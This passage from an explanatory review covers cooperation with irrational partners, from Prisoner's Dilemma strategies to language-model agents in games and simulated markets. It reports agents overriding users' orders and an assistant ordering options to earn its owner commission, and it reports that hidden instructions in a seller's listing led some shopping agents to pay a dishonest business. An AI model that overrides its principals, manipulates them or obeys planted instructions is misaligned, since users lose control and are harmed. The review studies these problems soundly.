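| Grim trigger: defect for ever after any defection | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit for tat, *g* = 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| Tit for two tats: defect only after two defections in a row | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeat an action that earned 3 or 5, otherwise switch | 2.95 | 0.50 |

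A partner who works out tit for two tats, the strategy that looks best in the table, can defect every second round and average 4, leaving the forgiving player with 1.5. Generous tit for tat avoids this by forgiving at random, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. But a constant defector averages 3 against that strategy, the same as it would get by cooperating, so it has no reason to stop.

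More general results also support forgiveness. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) shows that unforgiving strategies earn less than forgiving ones when players are very patient and mistakes are rare. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found exceptions in a version where players take turns. Forgiveness failed there if cooperation was worth too little or if exploiters already dominated the population.

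The one-third rule is a compromise that limits the damage from honest mistakes while still protecting against a partner who would take advantage of more generosity. If Sam reciprocates and defects only by accident, retaliation can't prevent his accidents and will provoke him into further defections. The more certain Ruth is that Sam is this kind of partner, the more she should forgive.

### Waiting for evidence before punishing

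Tit for tat reacts to a single move. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) proposes reacting only when a partner's whole record would be unlikely if they had kept to the agreement. The paper compares this to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's blood values over time and impose penalties only when natural variation is unlikely to explain them.

The players first agree on each player's strategy, which may include random choices. They cooperate until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that a player is following their agreed strategy, and then switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means defecting.

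One version of the test uses the same kind of running product as the test by Gauthier and colleagues. After each round, Ruth multiplies her total by:

(the share of earlier rounds in which Sam took the action he has just taken) / (the agreed probability of that action)

The calculation adds one to the count of each action so that no share is ever zero. Ruth punishes when the total reaches the number of players divided by γ, where γ is the largest acceptable probability that anyone will ever punish by mistake. With two players and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 40.

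Suppose they agree that each will cooperate 95% of the time, which allows for some slips. If Sam defects 30% of the time, Ruth will typically detect it in fewer than 20 rounds. But if he always cooperates, the total reaches 40 after 173 rounds and Ruth starts punishing him. The test is for any departure from the agreed strategy, including an improvement. Anyone using it to allow for mistakes would need a version that ignores error rates below the agreed one.

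Capitaine and colleagues prove that patient players can sustain almost any agreement this way, provided it gives each of them at least what the punishment equilibrium would. The slower the detection, the more patient they have to be. The guarantee covers only partners who deviate at a constant rate. A partner who first cooperates for a long time can build up a good record and then deviate for a while before the test detects it.

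A second version deals with this by dividing the game into batches of equal length and testing each batch separately. After each batch, the players compare how often each action occurred with how often it should have. This deters every kind of deviation, because a good record in one batch doesn't carry over to the next. But each batch adds another chance of a false alarm. If the agreed strategies involve any randomness and the threshold isn't too lenient, players who keep to the agreement will eventually punish each other with probability one.

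The batches in the proof are also very long. To keep any gain from deviating below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, two players with two actions each would need batches of about 1.1 million rounds. They would also have to value a payoff one batch later at more than 99% of the same payoff now. Shorter batches may work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Permanent punishment makes sense as a threat to a partner who can choose to behave, but it is a poor response to one who can't. If Sam defects 30% of the time by accident, Ruth still averages 2.1 when she cooperates, compared with 1 if they both defect for ever. A temporary punishment would reduce her payoff less. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studies games in which players keep revising their choices until a deadline. In those games, limited retaliation led to higher payoffs than a grim trigger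 when players made occasional mistakes.

### Adapting to a partner who won't change

Some partners don't respond to forgiveness or punishment. Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments from Google and DeepMind, tests whether agents can cope with such partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 environments and over 250 test scenarios. Agents can practise in an environment without limit, but they first meet the other players in a scenario during the test.

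In one scenario, 16 players grow red, green and blue berries. The more plants there are of one colour, the faster berries of that colour ripen. The four agents under test prefer red berries, which give them 2 points each instead of 1, but the other twelve players mostly plant green. The agents do best by planting green too. If they kept a quarter of the plants red, berries would ripen at 62.5% of the rate they would if all the plants were green. Even counting each red berry double, the harvest would be worth about 31% less to them.

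The green planters aren't necessarily irrational, since they may like green berries. In a scenario closer to real irrationality, pairs of players row across a river to reach apples. If both paddle, the boat moves one place every three time steps. If either flails, the boat has only a 10% chance of moving at each step, and a partner who paddles loses half a point. When all the other players always flail, the agent should flail too, although both rowers would do better if both paddled.

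Another scenario includes one player who paddles and four who flail. Over eight races, the agent has time to find the good partner and stay with them. Two-player studies often lack this option because the players can't change partners.

Patience also matters. In Clean Up, players have to leave an orchard to clean a river, because apples stop growing when the water is too dirty. In one scenario, the other players eat for 200 steps and then clean for 200. Agapiou and colleagues warn that agents may conclude that nobody else will ever clean, and focus on punishing them instead.

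The standard learning methods that Agapiou and colleagues tried left much room for improvement, and scored close to random on a group of cooking tasks. In one scenario, an agent that moved at random did better than all the trained agents, because it stayed out of its competent partners' way while the trained agents interfered. The researchers didn't tune the methods carefully, and the results date from 2022, so they are weak evidence of what current agents could achieve.

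### Learning to work with people

Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study cooperation with people. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained neural networks to imitate them.

They then compared a program trained with an imitation of a person to programs trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other programs. In the first test, each program cooked with a second imitation, trained on different recordings. The programs trained without human data did very well with programs like themselves but much worse with this partner. The program trained with the first imitation did considerably better with it.

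A study with 60 people had a similar but weaker result. Each person played with one type of program in all five kitchens. The program trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each of the other types was statistically significant.

Self-trained programs had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, one program used only the top pot, and waited there for a person who was busy filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the programs acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Neither direction is better, so it wasn't irrational for people to go the other way. The programs acted as if a good partner would never follow a convention unfamiliar to them.

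People also learned to work around these habits, which probably explains why the differences were smaller than in the simulation. The human model couldn't adapt this way, so a program trained with it never learned to take advantage of a partner's flexibility.

A human model isn't always an improvement. Carroll and colleagues also tested software that planned each step on the assumption that its partner would act exactly as the model predicted. When the partner was the second imitation instead, the software got stuck in loops and could do much worse than with a correct model. The researchers also considered whether their main result arose only because the human model exposed the program to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, because training with a population of programs should also add variety but didn't solve the problem.

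Later studies looked for ways to prepare for more kinds of partner:

- *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup. A program trained with a pool of skilled partners added onions to the person's tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper recommends training with partners who have different preferences, even if those preferences lower the score.
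- *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program called CoMeDi to handle several conventions. With 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four programs to score significantly above 3.25, the average for people paired with an expert human partner. Fewer than half of 5,000 recorded situations clearly matched a single convention, so preparing for a few standard styles of play may not be enough.
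- *CooT* (2025) takes a different approach, in which the program learns to coordinate from its recent experience with the partner. Its human study used three kitchens, and each participant played with seven different programs in each one.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They move at the same time, and an army usually needs support from other units to advance against resistance. Players start with only three or four units each, so they often benefit from a rival's support. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and co-authors at Meta trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play. It beat the best humans in a two-player version. In the full game, its strategy was incompatible with the strategies of programs trained on human play, even when there was no negotiation.

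The researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. Self-play can find one of them, but it may not be the one people use. An alternative called piKL, which Athul Paul Jacob and co-authors published in 2022, looks for strong moves without straying far from human habits. It chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to:

τ(*a*) × e<sup>*Q*(*a*)/λ</sup>

Here τ(*a*) is how often people would take action *a*, *Q*(*a*) is the action's estimated value, and λ controls how much τ(*a*) counts. If people took all actions equally often, the formula would be the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ.

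Suppose people make a customary move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the program estimates that the unusual move is worth 1 more than the customary one. It will choose the unusual move 11% of the time if λ is 10, 23% if λ is 1 and 94% if λ is 0.2. The program therefore mostly follows custom unless the estimated gain is large compared with λ. This is sensible because the estimate may depend on other players understanding a move they rarely see.

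Bakhtin and co-authors combined this idea with self-play and tested two versions against 62 people in 200 games without negotiation. The two versions came first and third in the ratings. Cicero, a related program from Meta that also negotiated in writing, played 40 online games in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

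A program can win at Diplomacy without being a good partner. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and co-authors ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy and was still limited in how it communicated. In 2025, Alexander Duffy and co-authors released software that lets general language models play the full game without special training, so researchers no longer need a program like Cicero to study negotiation in Diplomacy.

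### Which adversarial tools carry over

Opponent models are at least as useful with a partner as with a rival, but they need to include how the partner reacts. Ruth can't predict whether Sam will retaliate just by counting his past moves. The model also needs to include what the partner wants, or a program meant to help may ruin the tomato soup.

Sequential tests can also be used for cooperation if they compare behaviour with what the partners agreed to do. Test-then-punish does this, so unlike the payoff test by Gauthier and colleagues, it doesn't treat agreed cooperation as a deviation.

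Loss limits also work with an irrational partner, because a player can calculate the worst case from their own payoffs. A player who uses generous tit for tat with *g* at one third will average at least 0.67 points a round in the long run, whatever the other player does, which is only a third of a point less than constant defection guarantees.

In other games, the same kind of limit rules out nearly all cooperation. In the game with Risky and Safe, a player who accepts a worst-case loss of 0.15 a round can play Risky only about once in 700 rounds, even with a partner who never makes mistakes. The limit protects against a partner who always plays R, which would also hurt that partner. If the partner has a good record, it is more sensible to limit the expected loss at error rates consistent with the evidence.

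An agent that aims to cooperate needs an objective that includes more than its own payoff. A best response maximises only that payoff, so an agent that plays it will exploit any partner who can't or won't retaliate. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest treating an irrational agent as a type of opponent, which helps with prediction but doesn't solve this problem.

A fixed amount of concern for the partner's payoff doesn't work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because anyone who cares enough not to exploit a partner who always cooperates will also let a partner who always defects exploit them. Suppose Ruth values each point for Sam at *w* points for herself. If Sam always cooperates, she gets 3 + 3*w* from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so she will cooperate only if *w* is at least two thirds. If he always defects, she gets 5*w* from cooperating and 1 + *w* from defecting, so she will cooperate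 whenever *w* is above one quarter.

The Melting Pot results show a similar tension. Some agents learned to maximise the group's average reward instead of their own. They were the only ones to do significantly better than random in Clean Up, and they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Overall, however, they did worse than the self-interested agents, partly because a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that a successful agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for the group differently depending on the situation.

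## When people and language-model agents deal with each other

Developers trained each of the cooking and Diplomacy programs for a single game, and several of the best had learned from records of people playing that game. A language model usually gets no such preparation. It may have to predict a customer's answer, buy from a stranger's software or carry out an order that looks like a mistake, using only its general training and its instructions.

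### How rational language models expect people to be

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They took 9,831 problems from an existing collection of human choices and compared the models' predictions with what people had chosen and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout.

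| | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| People | 0.48 | |

Reasoning made the predictions more accurate, but also made them follow the rule far more closely than people do. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

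The rule isn't quite the same as rationality. Someone who takes 5 dollars for certain over a 50% chance of 11 may dislike risk. So some of the gap may come from overlooking a common preference rather than from overestimating how well people reason, though the predictions are wrong either way.

People make a similar assumption about one another. In a second experiment, the models saw which sweets someone had chosen and judged how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to the ranking of an ideal observer who assumes that choices are roughly rational. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectations of others rather than their actual behaviour. A model's account of human behaviour can therefore seem convincing to readers and still be wrong.

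Those models are now old. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models on 12 tasks, including predicting people's moves in economic games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 stood out, but the tasks were difficult for every model. General-purpose models predicted people's average behaviour fairly well but underestimated how much people differ. Models trained specifically on behavioural data captured more of this variation but were often worse at predicting individuals.

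Underestimating how much strangers vary can lead to bad choices. In the game with Risky and Safe, a model that predicts L for everyone could be right for 95% of strangers, but a player who relied on it and chose Risky would still lose points on average.

### Playing against people and programs

The game "guess two thirds of the average" shows what happens when a player overestimates the others. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 versions of the game that economists had already run with people, and collected 50 answers to each. The prompt described the opponents, who in one version were 17 undergraduates like those in Nagel's 1995 experiment, where the best guess was about 24.

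| Model | Average guess |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 |

Alekseenko and colleagues describe the models as more sophisticated than the people in the original experiments, because the models' guesses are generally closer to the equilibrium of 0. But the model closest to equilibrium would have done worst against these students. Paraphrasing the prompt also changed the results, raising GPT-4o mini's average to 33.5 and halving Gemini's to 7.5. Both prompts told the model that it had the same abilities as its opponents, which may also have affected its guess.

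The models adjusted their guesses to the description of their opponents. Gemini's average guess was 0.4 against people described as scoring high on a test of careful thinking, and 24.9 against people described as scoring low. GPT-4o mini changed its guess much less, from 19.4 to 23.9.

In a two-player version of the game, the models made a clear mistake. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always nearer the lower number, so a player who guesses 0 can't lose. Against first-year students, the five models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. No prediction about the opponent could make these guesses better than 0. People often make the same mistake. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0.

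In one answer, GPT-4o mini reasoned like a level-2 player and guessed 22, which is sensible in a large group but not with two players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a model may learn a fixed depth of reasoning for a type of game during training, then apply it whenever it recognises that type. This could explain the guess.

Newer models won't necessarily predict people better. The same paper notes recent findings that more capable models play closer to equilibrium and less like people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that differences between people and models in standard games persist across model generations and prompts.

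Models do better when they can observe an opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how four models and 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's last move, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves. The strongest models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, won more often than people and could beat more complex programs.

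To find out why, the researchers used software that writes and improves short programs to predict each player's moves. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than the best one for people. It also took account of what other moves would have earned. These programs describe behaviour well, but they may not show how a model or a person decides. The researchers worked for Google and disclosed that the company makes some of the models they tested.

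In the gambles and guessing games, the models had only a description of other people, while in rock-paper-scissors they had hundreds of moves to learn from. A model may therefore overestimate how rational its opponent is at first and still correct this later. But the rock-paper-scissors opponents were programs with stable rules, whereas people change their habits, especially when they start losing.

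People, in turn, seem to expect language models to be rational. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a paid experiment in which the same people played the guessing game against other people and against language models. They chose significantly lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0. Those who reasoned well about the game were especially likely to make this shift.

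Whether 0 is a good choice depends on which model the opponents are. If every opponent guessed 22, as GPT-4o did on average against undergraduates, the best guess would be just under 15. If they all guessed 2.8, as Llama 4 Maverick did, the best guess would be just under 2. People can therefore make the same mistake as models if they assume that all their opponents are equally rational.

### How language-model agents shop

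Companies have begun to offer agents that buy things for people and agents that answer customers for businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study how the two kinds of agent deal with each other. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one.

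A meal that lacks anything the customer asked for is worth nothing. Otherwise it is worth twice the average price, minus what the agent paid. Each customer's agent had instructions to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but those built on commercial models still did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest matching menu without checking the other requirements.

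In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A rational agent should lose little or nothing from extra results, because it can ignore them. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

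The agents also favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was smaller in some cases. For example, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

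A customer loses nothing when an agent accepts the first of several equally good offers, but does lose if a better offer would have arrived a moment later. Bansal and colleagues suggest this habit may also explain why more search results did harm. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first and accept it.

A business that knows about this habit has more reason to reply quickly than to lower its prices. The researchers also tested direct manipulation by adding false awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to a restaurant's description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

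These tactics exploit different weaknesses. A buyer who can't check a claimed award may be right to give it some weight, so being misled by it isn't necessarily irrational. But an agent that obeys a seller's instruction to ignore all other restaurants is no longer doing what its customer asked.

The simulation used 2025 models, and its agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases. Newer agents may do better, but labels still swayed most of the models in Buchanan and Foster's 2026 tests.

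### Poor reasoning or a different goal

Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives. This is right by the customer's standards, because the instructions stated the goal clearly. But an agent's training may have rewarded finishing quickly or being agreeable. If so, accepting the first offer might serve what the training rewarded, and look irrational only to someone who expected the agent to follow its instructions.

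Some failures are hard to explain this way. One small model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes stopped before paying, bought things without clear criteria, or criticised its own actions while carrying them out, and no plausible training goal would favour all of these behaviours.

Evidence on other biases is more mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, advanced large models often gave the rational answer. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases.

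If a reminder is enough to correct a bias, the model was capable of the better answer but didn't give it by default. The human-like preferences may not be mistakes, since disliking risk is a matter of taste. They still cause trouble if the agent is supposed to act on its customer's preferences.

To fix an agent's habit of accepting the first offer, a customer needs to know its cause, although a seller can exploit the habit without knowing it. The customer could investigate by telling the agent to collect three offers before paying. If the agent then picks the best one, clearer instructions solve the problem. If it still picks the first, it either compares offers badly or is pursuing some other goal, and the customer should make the final choice.

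### Why an assistant might disobey

An assistant may also have to deal with its own user's mistakes. The simplest policy is to follow every order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that an assistant can do better if its user is not perfectly rational. Their argument has five steps:

1. The user and the assistant want the same results, but only the user knows what she values. In each round she gives an order, and the assistant either follows it or does something else. She makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model.
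2. An assistant that always obeys achieves exactly what the orders are worth. To do better, it must sometimes disobey.
3. The assistant uses the orders so far to estimate what she values, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Obeying is always one of the possible actions, so this policy can't do worse on average than strict obedience.
4. If the user were perfectly rational, her order would always be the best action and the assistant would always obey. Because she isn't, it can improve on some of her orders.
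5. As it sees more orders, its estimate approaches the truth. Eventually it follows only the orders that are right.

A less rational user has more to gain from an assistant in the end, but her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants, so the assistant takes longer to learn it. An assistant that is certain its user is rational has no reason to question any order. If language models overestimate people's rationality, as Liu and colleagues found, an assistant built on one may follow orders too readily.

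Suppose a woman orders coffee or tea every morning. She always prefers coffee, which is worth 1 to her, while tea is worth 0. With β = 2, she orders tea by mistake 12% of the time, so an assistant that always brings what she orders averages 0.88 a day. After four orders for coffee and one for tea, an assistant that started with no idea of her taste puts the odds that she prefers coffee at about 400 to 1. It therefore brings coffee every day, even when she orders tea, and averages 1.

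### When the assistant is wrong about its user

The guarantee in the third step holds only if the assistant's model of the user is correct. Suppose the woman has a sore throat one day in five and wants tea on those days, but the assistant's model leaves this out. She still orders coffee on most days, so the assistant becomes more and more certain that she always wants it. Bringing coffee every day averages 0.80, while obeying her still averages 0.88. Always bringing coffee is better than obeying her only if she wants tea on fewer than 12% of days, the rate at which she makes mistakes.

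Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the user. An assistant whose model left out some features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An assistant whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than if it had always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving the assistant a model with too many features rather than too few.

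Misjudging how often the user makes mistakes can be less serious. Milli and colleagues studied an assistant that estimates the user's values by finding those that make her orders most likely, without using any earlier beliefs about her. With the wrong β, this assistant's estimates of how much she values things are all off by the same factor, so it still takes the same actions. If an assistant combines her orders with earlier beliefs, a wrong β can change its actions, because β determines how much weight the orders get.

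The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The assistant obeys the first few orders (ten in the simulations), then checks whether some set of preferences would make each one, taken separately, the best choice. If too many orders fail this check, the model is missing something and the assistant should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

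This test would not help the woman with the sore throat, because it detects only orders that no preference in the assistant's model could explain. An order for tea makes sense for someone who prefers tea, so each of her orders would pass on its own.

The theory also assumes that the user doesn't react to being overruled. A person who knows that her assistant sometimes ignores her may repeat herself, exaggerate or stop using it. Her orders would then mean something different from what the assistant had learned.

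### Comply, ask, warn or override

Milli and colleagues' assistant can only obey or disobey, but a real assistant can also ask questions. Suppose that it asks "Are you sure?" whenever the woman orders tea, that she answers correctly, and that the annoyance of each question lowers her result by 0.05. The table shows her average result per day.

| Response to an order for tea | She never wants tea | She wants tea one day in five |
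|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ask | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Override | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Asking is almost as good as overriding when the assistant's model is right, and much better when the model is wrong. When the model is wrong, asking also beats complying as long as the penalty for each question is less than about 0.35. The advantage disappears if she says yes without thinking, which becomes more likely the more often the assistant asks.

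A warning is more suitable than a question when the user can still correct the mistake afterwards, because it doesn't hold up the task. For example, an assistant can place an order that the shop will cancel for free, and mention that the size differs from the user's last order. It should ask and wait for an answer before making an irreversible payment.

Refusal is easier to accept if the assistant offers another way to reach the goal. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to carry a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to bring a trolley. In the paper's method, people rate each response on factors such as safety, trust and who would be to blame for an accident.

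Overriding an order makes the most sense when the order is clearly a mistake and delay or obedience could cause serious harm. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. But the same car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in snow. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that machines can also be wrong to refuse, so their operators should sometimes not accept the refusal. If an assistant can override its user, the user therefore needs a way to overrule it.

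### Using a bias to help or to manipulate

An assistant that knows its user's biases can influence her without disobeying any order. Suppose a traveller chooses between two flights without comparing them, and picks the first one listed 70% of the time. Flight A is worth 10 more to her than flight B, but the assistant's owner earns a commission of 5 on flight B.

| First on the list | Traveller's average gain over flight B | Owner's average commission |
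|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 7 | 1.50 |
| Flight B | 3 | 3.50 |

Listing B first leaves the traveller worse off by 4 on average and earns the owner 2. The assistant needs the same knowledge of the traveller's habit whether it helps her or exploits her, and both lists contain only true information.

In a trust game that Dezfouli and colleagues ran with people, the same method significantly raised one program's own earnings and helped another divide earnings more equally.

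Such influence can do harm even when the assistant means well. If the assistant misjudges which flight suits the traveller, listing its favourite first makes her worse off, as in the example of the assistant that always brought coffee. A random order would give her an average gain of 5, and putting the favourite first improves on that only if the assistant is right more than half the time. If the assistant explains why it listed flight A first, she may notice an error, such as a connection she can't make.

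The traveller can't tell from a single list whose interests it serves. An auditor with access to the assistant could submit the same requests with the commissions set to zero. If flight A then moves to the top, the commissions influenced the original order.

Market designers can also keep businesses from exploiting agents' habits. In a market like the one Bansal and colleagues simulated, the operator could hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together in random order. An agent that picked the first offer on the list would choose badly as often as before, but businesses would gain nothing by replying faster.
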